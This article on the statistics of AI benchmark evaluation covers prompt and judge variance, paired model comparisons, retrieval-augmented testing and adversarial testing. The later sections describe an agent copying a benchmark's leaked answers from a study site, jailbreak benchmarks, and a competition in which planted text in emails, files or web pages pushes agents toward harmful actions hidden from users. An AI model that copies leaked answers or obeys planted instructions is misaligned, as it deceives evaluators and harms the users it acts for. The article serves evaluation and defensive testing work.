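Whether a term belongs in the error bar depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions of the same kind). The same distinction applies to templates. Here are the standard errors for the invented benchmark, with 1,000 items and one template.

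| | This template only | Templates like this one |
|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 items only | At most 0.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Items like these | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |

The top-left figure covers only chance differences between runs. A company that will use one template and wants to know how it does on new questions can use the 1.4. Someone who wants to know whether another laboratory would get the same score on the same benchmark needs the 3.1. All four figures describe the same 72%, so readers can learn little from a published error bar without knowing what it covers.

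Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which relate the chance of a correct answer to a model's ability and a question's difficulty, much as PromptEval relates it to a template's quality and an item's difficulty. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, states that some pairs of models differed significantly on the exact questions in GPQA-Diamond but not on the wider population of similar questions. The mixed models gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions than a simple average, and the added precision holds only when those assumptions fit the data.

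The statistical models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the tables task, while scores varied less from question to question on the fallacies task. The averages don't show this difference, which matters to anyone who will ask each question only once.

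### Half the variance, or 2.7% of it

Published estimates of how much prompts matter seem to contradict each other. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in correctness to prompts for most open-weight models, and more than 25% for commercial ones. On MMLU, the share is over half, but Messing attributes only 2.7% of the error in an MMLU score to prompts.

The prompts were very different. Brittlebench includes heavy typos and rows of quotation marks, while Messing used four ordinary variants, whose scores ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. But most of the apparent conflict arises because the two shares are fractions of different totals.

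Brittlebench splits the variance of individual marks into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between items' average marks + average variance within an item

The second part counts as prompt variance, and dividing it by the total gives the brittleness score. An item adds to the prompt variance whenever the model answers it correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others, even if the overall score is the same for every prompt.

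Suppose a model is tested on a large set of items with ten prompts. It gets every item right with eight of the prompts, but which eight varies from item to item, balanced so that each prompt scores 80%. The spread between prompts is zero. Each item's average is also 80%, so there is no variance between items. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, all of it within items, and the brittleness score is 100%. A tester who used any one of these prompts would get the correct overall score, but a user who reworded a question could easily get a different answer.

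In the formula for the mean, this model's item and prompt variances are zero, so all the variance is in the remainder, which shrinks with every call. In Messing's MMLU analysis, too, the part of prompt sensitivity that differs from item to item has almost averaged out. Most of the remaining prompt sensitivity is the effect of a template on the overall score, which he divided by four because he used four templates. The earlier invented benchmark shows how far the shares can differ for the same model.

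| Measure | Calculation | Share due to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Brittleness score | (0.0009 + 0.05) / 0.2009 | 25% |
| Share of the error in a mean from 1,000 items and one template | 0.0009 / 0.0011 | 82% |
| Share of the error in a mean from 1,000 calls over ten templates | 0.00009 / 0.00029 | 31% |

The 2.7% is also specific to a small test. Messing used only 200 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the error. If the differences between his four templates are real, their standard deviation is about 0.7 points, and they would account for more than 80% of the error when running one template on the full benchmark, though that error would be much smaller.

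His figure also depends on leaving out a fifth prompt, which didn't ask for a letter. Many replies to it ran past the length limit, and including them as wrong answers would raise the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Leaving the prompt out is reasonable because it asks for a different kind of answer, but the change shows how one scoring problem can dominate an analysis of variance.

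The brittleness score also includes run-to-run noise because each prompt ran only once, so Romanou and colleagues describe their prompt share as an upper bound. Running an unchanged template a second time, as the previous section recommends, can separate this noise from the effect of the prompt. For marks of 0 or 1, the variance from chance is half the share of marks that change between the two runs. If 6% of the marks change, chance accounts for 0.03 of the remainder of 0.05, and the other 0.02 comes from templates suiting some items better than others.

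The second run must consist of new replies. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of repeated requests to LLM judges initially returned stored copies, because the service between the tester and the judges was caching responses. This made the judges seem perfectly consistent until logging each response's unique identifier revealed the problem.

A brittleness score can also be high when results barely vary. If a model gets 98% of answers right on a benchmark and its errors fall on different items with each prompt, all the variance is within items, but the total is small. Romanou and colleagues suggest that something like this explains the high brittleness scores on MMLU and GPQA, where models may already know most of what the questions test. Reports should therefore give the brittleness score alongside either the standard deviation across templates or the percentage of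 items whose marks change.

### Using a pilot to spend the budget

The largest source of error may be something other than the prompt. Messing's approach covers every stage from the item to the judge, so he calls it total evaluation error, after the total survey error that pollsters use. One of his tests uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with 141 replies from four models and a panel of three LLM judges.

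| Source | Share of the error variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges' average marks | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to prompt wording | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording alone | Under 0.5% |

Despite the last row, wording still matters to a tester who uses one judge. A new wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient, and these effects cancel out in the average. The three sources that involve judges account for 73% of the variance, and for 68% to 83% when any one judge is left out. These shares come from one small panel, so another set of judges could give quite different ones. MLCommons, which releases AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work, though the results are not favorable to benchmarks of this kind. Since version 1.2, AILuminate has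 used a specially trained evaluator, so the table doesn't describe the error in its current official scores.

These variances let an evaluator predict a design's error before running it. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cuts the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats costs 120 times as much as the original design and cuts the standard error by only about another 5%.

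Messing recommends starting with a small pilot in which every plausible judge marks the same items with every prompt. The tester estimates the variances from the pilot, puts different numbers of items, prompts and judges into the formula, and spends the rest of the budget on the design with the lowest predicted error. The pilot can only measure variation among the prompts and judges it includes, so he treats the results as a diagnosis rather than a rule to follow mechanically.

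He tried this on the 200 MMLU questions, starting with a pilot of 30. The plan he got from the formula was to add questions until all 200 were in use, and then add prompts. At larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of one that asked each question once with a single prompt, which had nothing more to average over once it ran out of questions. Asking each question three times with one prompt was worse at every budget, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot-based plan.

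### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, the error in the gap between them is smaller than their separate error bars suggest. Both models tend to find the same questions hard, and Wang uses the standard formula for a paired comparison to take advantage of this:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is high when the models get the same questions right. Suppose both models are right on 685 of 1,000 questions, only A is right on 80, only B on 50, and neither on 185. A leads 76.5% to 73.5%. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives the gap a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval of −0.8 to 6.8. Comparing the models question by question gives a standard error of 1.1 points and an interval of 0.8 to 5.2, so A's lead on these questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

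Averaging several answers to each question helps too. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging removes only prediction noise, but this was usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons of similar models. For HumanEval, which has 164 questions, he estimates the smallest statistically significant gap between two typical models that score about 50%.

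| Method | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Separate error bars | 11 |
| Separate error bars, several answers averaged | 8 |
| Paired comparison | 8 |
| Paired comparison, several answers averaged | 2 to 4 |

Readers who have only published scores can use a rule of thumb that Wang bases on more than 100,000 pairs of models. The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score.

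Neither pairing nor averaging removes the error introduced by a shared template, because each model can react to the template differently. In the 2023 format experiment, the gap between two models had a standard deviation of roughly 5.0 points across formats. A gap measured in one format would therefore have to be nearly 10 points to be convincing, even with unlimited questions and perfectly repeatable answers. With ten formats, the threshold falls to about 3 points. Newer models may vary less. A tester can check by calculating model A's mark minus model B's for every item and template, then using these differences in place of the marks in the formula for the mean.

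Anand applies the same reasoning to judges that score replies on a scale of 0 to 5. If a judge favours one system over another, more questions can't correct it. With one judge and 30 questions from each of four sets, the smallest detectable gap was 0.58 to 1.24 points, and with unlimited questions it would still be 0.40 to 1.09. The median of 60 improvements sampled from published papers was 0.28. These thresholds come from a panel that included a deliberately weak judge, so a better panel should detect somewhat smaller gaps. Asking judges to choose between two replies almost eliminated the problem. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so each pair needs judging in both orders.

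For systems that act through tools, the harness takes the place of the template. Messing reanalysed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, for 17 models under six harnesses. The leaderboard's error bars account only for repeated attempts at the same tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When he added the variation from tasks and harnesses, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs. These wider error bars are the right ones for a general claim that one model is better at such tasks. A company that has already chosen its harness should leave out the harness variation and compare the models in that harness, on the same tasks.

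## Testing a benchmark with retrieved documents

A model's closed-book score is a poor guide to its score with retrieved documents, because documents can supply answers the model lacks or lead it to change correct ones. Documents that contain the answer can also change what the benchmark measures from memory to reading comprehension.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on general and biomedical questions. Mistral-7B's closed-book performance varied by dataset, but it did best of the three when the models had the correct passages. Misspelled questions also caused large losses in closed-book runs, but the models mostly recovered when they had the correct passage, especially if only 10% of the words contained typos.

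### Choices that affect the score

A RAG test has more settings than a closed-book one. Besides the template and the scorer, the tester has to choose at least six others.

| Choice | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Corpus (the collection of documents) and its date | Whether the answer is there, and whether it is still correct |
| Retriever (the search component) | Which documents reach the model |
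| Number of documents | The chance of including the right one, and the amount of irrelevant text around it |
| Order | Where the right document sits in the prompt |
| Chunking (how the software cuts documents into passages) | Whether the answer survives in one piece |
| Delivery | Whether documents arrive in the prompt or through a tool, and whether the model can decline to search |

A benchmark result can depend entirely on what the corpus contains. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) built a corpus from about 2% of English Wikipedia. No retriever found a passage with the answer to any of 500 questions on obscure subjects. Pandey left those questions out because a score on them would have measured the gaps in the corpus.

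Splitting documents into chunks can remove answers before the search begins. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) split the source texts for 500 questions into chunks and discarded very short leftovers. With 80-token chunks, 23 questions lost their answers, compared with only three at 140 tokens.

Muthyam also varied the number of passages. Increasing it from two to five raised the share of questions for which the search found the right source from 72.6% to 83.4%. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answer (F1), peaked at 0.540 with three passages and fell to 0.426 with five. Muthyam suggests that the extra text diluted the model's attention, but truncation may be a simpler explanation. The model, Flan-T5-base, is small and old, and the software cut off its input at 512 tokens. With five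 passages, the input averaged 470 tokens, and the question came after the passages, so the longest prompts may have lost the question. Logging the length of every prompt would show which ones were cut off.

The choice of retriever can matter as much as the choice of model. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) gave models 830 hard research questions and a fixed corpus of about 100,000 web documents. The models could search repeatedly with either BM25, which looks for shared words, or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings.

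| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

With BM25, GPT-5 answered nearly four times as many questions as GPT-4.1, but with the better retriever it answered only twice as many. To save money, Chen and colleagues showed the models only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer didn't appear in the first 512 tokens of any document that annotators had marked as containing it.

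Some systems have no separate retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an agent (a model that acts through tools) searches the BrowseComp-Plus documents with ordinary terminal commands instead of a search index. Comparing the two methods keeps the documents the same and changes only how the model searches them.

Testing every combination soon takes too many runs. Two retrievers, six document counts and three orders make 36 runs per question. For a product, it makes sense to start from the settings the product will use, vary one at a time, and then test a few combinations of settings that seem likely to interact, such as chunk size and number of documents.

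### Telling search failures from reading failures

A low RAG score doesn't show whether the search missed the right passage or the model misread it. The standard way to find out is to compare the closed-book run and the run with real retrieval against a third run, called the oracle condition, in which the tester gives the model the correct passage. Pandey uses this three-run design, as do Perçin and colleagues.

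Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 items right closed-book, 85 with the correct passage and 70 with real retrieval. It fails on 15 items even with the correct passage, so better search alone is unlikely to help with those. Perfect search could raise the real-retrieval score from 70 to about 85. These are net figures, so the tester should also log whether the search found the correct passage for each item and examine the items the model got wrong with real retrieval.

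| With the correct passage alone | Did the search find it? | Likely cause of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No | Search |
| Right | Yes | Distraction by the other documents, or a passage cut short before it reached the model |
| Wrong | Yes | Reading, or a fault in the passage, answer key or scorer |
| Wrong | No | Both search and reading |

If the model answered an item in any of these rows correctly closed-book, adding documents made its answer worse. A fourth run can help with the second row by adding the correct passage to the documents the search returned. This shows how much the other documents distract the model when the correct passage is present.

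Muthyam adds a check between searching and reading to see whether the text that reached the model still contained the answer after the software had trimmed it to fit. Without this check, a tester could blame the model for misreading a passage it never received.

The design depends on identifying the correct passage, which is difficult. Searching for the answer's text returns many unrelated passages when the answer is short, such as "South" or "5,000". Muthyam therefore counts a passage as correct only if it comes from the right source. Pandey identifies correct passages by the answer's text, so some may mention it only in passing. A text search can also miss correct passages. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about how many publications an author has. The answer is 7, but the web page used as evidence lists the publications without giving the total. Their annotators marked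 such pages as containing the answer.

When a model writes its own search queries, a search failure may come from the model rather than the retriever. In BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 found 16% of the relevant documents and o3 found 57% using the same BM25 index. GPT-4.1 searched about 10 times per question and o3 about 26 times. To test the retriever separately, a tester can save one model's queries and run them through each retriever.

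### How often documents make an answer worse

*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often ordinary search results help or harm a model's answers. The study used 1,891 items from five datasets, covering short factual questions, customer-support questions with long answers, and scientific claims to verify. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two retrievers and 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 documents. The documents appeared in the retriever's order, in reverse, or in an order set by a separate ranking model.

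They define three metrics. Let f(q, k, o) be the mark for question q with k documents in order o, and f(q, 0) the closed-book mark. The **no-degradation rate** is the share of all combinations of q, k and o for which

f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)

It counts how often the answer with documents is at least as good as the one without.

**Retrieval size robustness** does the same for larger and smaller numbers of documents. For each size after the first, it is the share of cases in which

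f(q, kᵢ, o) ≥ f(q, kⱼ, o) for every smaller size kⱼ

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with 5 and 10 documents, incorrectly with 25, and correctly again with 50, 75 and 100. Of the five sizes after the first, 25 is the only one where the model does worse than it did at a smaller size, so the question scores 4/5.

**Retrieval order robustness** is the average over questions and sizes of

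1 − 2σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the marks across the three orders. If the marks agree, the result is 1. If two are right and one is wrong, σ is 0.47 and the result is about 0.06.

The no-degradation rate is easy to misread because it includes items that were already wrong closed-book, which retrieval cannot make worse. In the earlier example of 100 invented items, 60 were right closed-book. If retrieval turns 8 right answers wrong and 18 wrong answers right, accuracy rises to 70% and the no-degradation rate is 92%. But the rate could not have fallen below 40%, because 40 items were already wrong. The share of right answers that retrieval turned wrong, 8 of 60 or 13%, is more useful to someone deciding whether to add retrieval to a model that already works well.

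Cao and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong scores 100% on all three metrics, so they also multiply the geometric mean of the metrics by the average task score. Reporting accuracy alongside the numbers of answers gained and lost also avoids this problem and is easier to interpret.

According to the paper's results section, all 11 models score above 75% on every metric, but the introduction gives this figure only for the geometric mean. Cao and colleagues call the robustness "surprisingly good", but if answers are marked simply right or wrong, an order robustness of 75% would mean that reordering the same documents changed the mark in about 27% of cases.

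Some of the change is also noise, because each set-up ran only once. Applying the same formula to two closed-book runs would give the no-degradation rate expected from chance alone.

The models did much worse on WixQA, the set of customer-support questions with long answers, where size robustness was only about 0.47 in a check on 50 questions. Cao and colleagues partly attribute this to the variability of long answers, but the metric also lowers the score. Long answers get fractional marks, so even a tiny drop counts as a failure, whereas two short answers often tie because both are right or both are wrong. If marks only fluctuated at random and never tied, the second size would beat the first half the time, the third would beat both earlier ones a third of the time, and so on. Robustness averaged over the five sizes after the first would then be 0.29, even though extra documents did no harm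 overall. A tester can reduce this effect by counting only drops larger than those between two identical runs.

For the scientific claims, removing the documents changes the task. The model has to decide whether the documents support a claim, but without them it can only judge whether the claim is true. A difference in results between the two runs could therefore come from the change in task rather than from how well the model uses the documents.

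Cao and colleagues estimate that perfect size robustness would add 8 points to GPT-5's accuracy and 15 to Qwen3-4B's, bringing the small model to about GPT-5's level. These figures are too optimistic as forecasts because the calculation keeps the best answer seen so far across all orders and sizes. By 100 documents, it has chosen the best of 18 attempts, including lucky ones.

### When searching is optional

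The same study also delivered the documents through a search tool. When the models could choose whether to call it, the Claude and Gemini models did so more than 99% of the time, Qwen3-4B 87% and GPT-5 only 33%. GPT-5 therefore answered two-thirds of the questions in this retrieval test from memory. If the call rate isn't reported, readers could easily attribute those answers to the documents.

A model that skips the search should perform at about its closed-book level, so skipping the search doesn't directly explain why the GPT and Qwen models also became less robust. Cao and colleagues suspect that the tool description in the prompt changed the answers. Adding that description to a closed-book run, with the tool switched off, would test this. Claude models did better when documents arrived as tool results than when they arrived in the user's message, so using only one delivery method can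 favour one company's models.

Showing a model its own closed-book answer along with the documents made it somewhat more robust but less likely to use the documents. The best accuracy at any size also fell for every model family except Claude. Disabling or minimizing reasoning made the Qwen and GPT models much less robust, even on simple factual questions.

### Why other tests give harsher results

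Retrieval performed much worse in Pandey's experiment, which used compressed versions of four small models. The largest, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without documents. The table shows its accuracy when Pandey added documents, on questions whose answers were in the corpus.

| Documents | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
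| Real search results | 48.8% | 8.0% |
| Correct passage | 58.4% | 14.6% |

With real search results, the expected change in accuracy is

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points

Even with the correct passage, the model wrongly answered more than 40% of the questions whose answers it had known, but it gained enough on the other questions to improve by 4.2 points overall. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model that it could ignore the documents hardly helped. It scored 12.5%, compared with 12.0% when told to answer from them and 19.5% without documents.

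The scorer probably exaggerates these losses because it requires an exact match. If the answer key has "1889", it marks "The Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889" wrong. A question counts as known only if the closed-book reply matched the key exactly, so a correct but wordier reply with documents looks like lost knowledge. More lenient marking raised the 14.6% in the table to about 21%. Pandey's small corpus also made the search results poor. The better of the two main retrievers put a passage with the answer in its top five for only 16.3% of questions.

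But much of the apparent conflict with Cao and colleagues comes from using different denominators. Qwen2.5-7B lost 51.2% of the 18.5% of questions it had answered correctly without documents. That is 9.5% of all questions, which gives a no-degradation rate of about 90%. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. In Pandey's test on 200 questions, it scored 24.0% without documents and between 16.5% and 17.5% with them. Even if retrieval had spoiled every right answer, its no-degradation rate there could not have fallen below 76%.

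In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition of robustness. A model that can answer a question without the document must still answer correctly whatever the document contains. If the model can't answer on its own and the document doesn't contain the answer, it must respond that the information isn't available. They tested nine models on questions about financial, economic and policy reports, using real search results as well as correct passages altered by deleting the answer or by translating the text into another language and back.

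Robustness to changes in the documents ranged from 0.36 for GPT-4.1-nano to 0.51 for Llama-3.1-70B. This measure counts a wrong answer that stays wrong as a failure, whereas the no-degradation rate counts it as a success. The questions were also hard for these models, whose robustness to altered questions was only 0.55 to 0.65 even with the correct passage. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models are consistently least robust to changed documents, but in their results, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini did worse with real search results than on the document measure as a whole.

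Errors in a query lower accuracy in large part by making the search results worse. Perçin and colleagues made five versions of each question for each type of change, such as adding typos ("when does the cannes film festival takr place"). Typos hurt retrievers that compare meanings more than they hurt BM25, while unnecessary words hurt BM25 more. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, final accuracy mostly rose and fell with the retriever's performance. On the biomedical questions, wordy or vague phrasing also affected how the models used the retrieved passages.

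Some of these changes do not strictly preserve meaning. For example, making a query vaguer by replacing "rapper" with "artist" removes information that the search may need. To separate a typo's effect on the retriever from its effect on the model, a tester can send the misspelled query to the retriever and the clean question to the model, then do the reverse.

Corrupted retrieval lowers scores too. Muthyam replaced each retrieved passage with a random one, with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. Between the lowest and highest levels, F1 fell by 19%, from 0.548 to 0.442. The search results included the right source 21% less often, a similar drop. F1 seems to have fallen mainly because evidence was missing, rather than because the random passages misled the model.

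Misleading documents do more harm than random ones. Cao and colleagues cite a study by Cuconasu and colleagues in which adding random documents sometimes improved accuracy, while irrelevant documents that the retriever had ranked highly lowered it. They also cite RAGuard, a benchmark with misleading Reddit posts, on which every RAG system did worse with such documents than without any. The corpora Cao and colleagues used themselves include Wikipedia and research abstracts, where deliberate misinformation should be rarer. Testers who report results with "noise" therefore need to describe what they added and how much.

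Realistic and synthetic tests answer different questions. The average loss from misleading documents is approximately

share of queries that return them × share of answers they spoil

If misleading documents spoil 40% of answers when they are retrieved, but are retrieved for only 5% of queries, the average loss is 2 percentage points. A realistic test would show little harm, while a synthetic test that supplied a misleading document every time would show a lot. Both results would be correct. The synthetic test measures the harm when a misleading document is retrieved, and the product's search logs can show how often that happens. The calculation no longer holds if an attacker can plant documents, because the attacker can make misleading documents turn up much more often.

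### When the benchmark's answers are online

Live web search creates a further problem for public benchmarks, because an agent may find the test's answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this on six medical benchmarks. In one case, the agent found the question and its answer on the study-help site Chegg, abandoned its reasoning and copied the answer.

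They distinguish three levels of leakage. In the mildest, the search results list a page connected with the benchmark or a site that hosts such material. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its source text but not the answer. In the most serious, the page it opens contains both the question and the answer. To detect the last two, they measured the longest run of text shared by the page and the question, and had an LLM judge look for the answer. On one benchmark with human labels, the judge found 83.3% of the answer leaks and produced no false positives.

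Most of the tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, which employs some of the researchers. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent's accuracy rose from 72.5% without web search to 87.3% with it. The agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions. Across all the benchmarks, it correctly answered more than 95% of the questions with leaked answers. By Wang and colleagues' counts, excluding those questions would lower the MedMCQA score to about 85%. Most of the gain from search would remain, although some could come from leaks the detector missed.

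The headline finding, that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%, comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general benchmark. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on the 77 for which it encountered no benchmark-related pages. The comparison assumes that the two groups are equally difficult, which is doubtful. On MedMCQA, accuracy was higher for questions without such pages (90.2%) than for those with them (86.1%), perhaps because the agent searches longer when a question is hard. A difference of 4 points could also easily be chance with only 77 questions. The agent found an explicit answer for just three of the 149.

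Running the same questions again with the leaking pages blocked would give a fairer estimate. The tester would need to identify those pages by their content, since copies of exam questions appear on forums and revision sites as well as data-hosting platforms. Saved search logs make this possible and also show how much the problem varies between agents. Tongyi DeepResearch found explicit answers to fewer than 3% of the questions in MedQA, another set of medical exam questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions.

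### Fixed corpora

A fixed corpus prevents this kind of leakage as long as it contains no copies of the benchmark. It also gives every model the same documents, so another team can repeat the test later. BrowseComp-Plus provides a fixed corpus for BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 research questions for agents with live web search.

To build the corpus, Chen and colleagues gave o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing evidence. To make the search difficult, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into simpler ones and added pages that Google returned for those simpler questions. The corpus has an average of about 6 supporting documents and 76 distracting ones per question.

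This process removed about a third of the original questions, because o3 found no evidence, the software couldn't download a page, or the annotators couldn't complete the chain of clues. The remaining 830 may therefore be easier than the full set and favor models that search as o3 does. A score on BrowseComp-Plus isn't comparable with one on the original benchmark, even for the same model.

*AgentWebBench* (2026) uses a much larger corpus, the 87 million English pages in a 2022 collection of about 200 million web pages. This is closer to the scale of real web search, but the pages are several years old. A model trained more recently may know that a fact has changed and lose marks for giving the current answer. For its research-report task, AgentWebBench keeps only questions whose supporting documents are in the corpus.

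That filter is reasonable for comparing search methods, but it removes a common situation for users, in which the documents don't contain the answer. Testers can restore it by deleting the supporting documents for some questions, then check whether the model reports that it can't find the answer. The closed-book run is essential here because it shows which questions the model can answer correctly without the documents.

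A fixed corpus also can't show how a product performs on today's web. The tester needs a live run to measure that, and should publish the date, the search provider and the saved pages with the score. Questions that have never been online are the safest choice, though they lose this advantage once an agent sends them to a public search engine.

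## Testing under adversarial prompts and documents

A search system can return a misleading document by accident, and a hurried user can misspell a question, but an attacker introduces such problems on purpose. The attacker only has to find one input that always makes the model fail. If nobody would normally type that input, it hardly affects an average over ordinary prompts, which counts each kind of prompt roughly as often as people send it.

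Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) show in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* how much safety results can change under attack. They sent eight open-weight models harmful requests in eleven categories, first in plain words and then rewritten with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. On plain requests, violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe replies of any category, at 1.56%, compared with 20.31% for sexual content. With the jailbreaks, the rates were 16.67% for violent crime and 17.67% for sexual content.

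### Three different tests

Researchers call at least three kinds of test "adversarial".

| Test | What the attacker controls | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case wording | The wording of an ordinary question | A wrong answer, although the right answer hasn't changed |
| Jailbreak | The user's message | Output that the model's rules forbid |
| Planted content | Part of a document, email or web page that the model reads | Following the attacker's instruction or accepting a false fact |

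A test of worst-case wording runs a prompt sweep but summarizes the results differently. The tester looks for the meaning-preserving change that lowers the score most, or counts an item as correct only if the model gets it right under every wording tried. A bad wording can come up without an attacker, since one user in a million may hit on it by chance. A search for the lowest score also tends to pick wordings that garble the question or cause scoring errors, so someone has to read the worst wordings and test them again on new items.

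In a jailbreak test, the user is the attacker and the right response is usually a refusal, whereas with planted content the user is the victim. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark, treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, the broader practice of using text in a model's input to get around the limits its developers set. The text can come from the user, a retrieved document or the output of a tool.

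### What a tester has to specify

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a success. Maple and colleagues sometimes couldn't reproduce the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks, partly because those papers defined success differently. Depending on the paper, an attack succeeded if the model didn't refuse, if it made a real attempt at the task, or only if its reply achieved the harmful aim. The same replies can give a much higher success rate under the loosest definition.

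The result also depends on what the attacker can see and change, how many attempts they get, and whether they adapt their attacks to the system being tested. Defences that withstand a fixed set of attacks often fail against adaptive ones.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which people tried to manipulate agents by planting text in material the agents would read.

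| | MLCommons v1.0 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get content that violates MLCommons' safety standard | Make an agent take a particular harmful action, usually without revealing it to the user |
| Access | A single text prompt | Part of one email, file or web page, with a view of the earlier conversation |
| Attempts | One reply to each attack prompt | About 272,000 in total |
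| Type of attack | Fixed | Adaptive |
| Scorer | A group of LLM judges | Usually a software check of the action and an LLM judge of the reply |

The choice of scorer can considerably change the measured attack success rate. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, an LLM judge classified 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. A run without any attack is a useful control, because a model can meet the attacker's goal for other reasons. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which uses long documents, a model reviewing papers met the attacker's goal 3% of the time without any planted instructions.

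A safety result also needs a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. Even a low rate of wrong refusals can be a problem when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a filter blocks every harmful request along with 5% of the harmless ones, it will block about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one.

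Ulurmak and Kurban recommend setting the number of attempts before the test. Otherwise a tester can stop when the result suits them, such as just after the first success or just before a likely one.

### How repeated attempts change the number

If each attempt to jailbreak a model has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts per request succeeds on about 63% of requests. If instead every attempt works on 1% of requests and no attempt works on the rest, the same attacker succeeds on only 1% of requests. A test with one attempt per request would measure a 1% success rate in both cases.

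Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. If request i has its own chance of success pᵢ, the share of n requests on which the attacker succeeds within k attempts is, on average,

(1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The middle row of this table combines the two extremes.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 10% | 63% |
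| 100% for one request in 200, 0.5% for the others | 1% | 5% | 40% |
| 100% for one request in 100, zero for the others | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester can tell these cases apart with little work by repeating the attempts that succeeded. About 1% of them would succeed again in the first row, half in the second and all in the third. Estimating the success rate after 100 attempts takes more work, because the tester also has to keep trying the requests that failed at first.

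The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they often aren't. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 usually produces much the same reply, so it adds little. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first. The tester should therefore say whether an "attempt" is a repeat of the same prompt or a new one.

Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies at random, 100 attempts per request will produce at least one false success on 63% of requests, even if the model never fails. Reading the apparent successes before counting them would prevent this.

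Another approach is to report the cost of an attack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Testers then don't have to choose an arbitrary number of attempts, though the estimate still depends on how good they were at finding attacks.

### MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark

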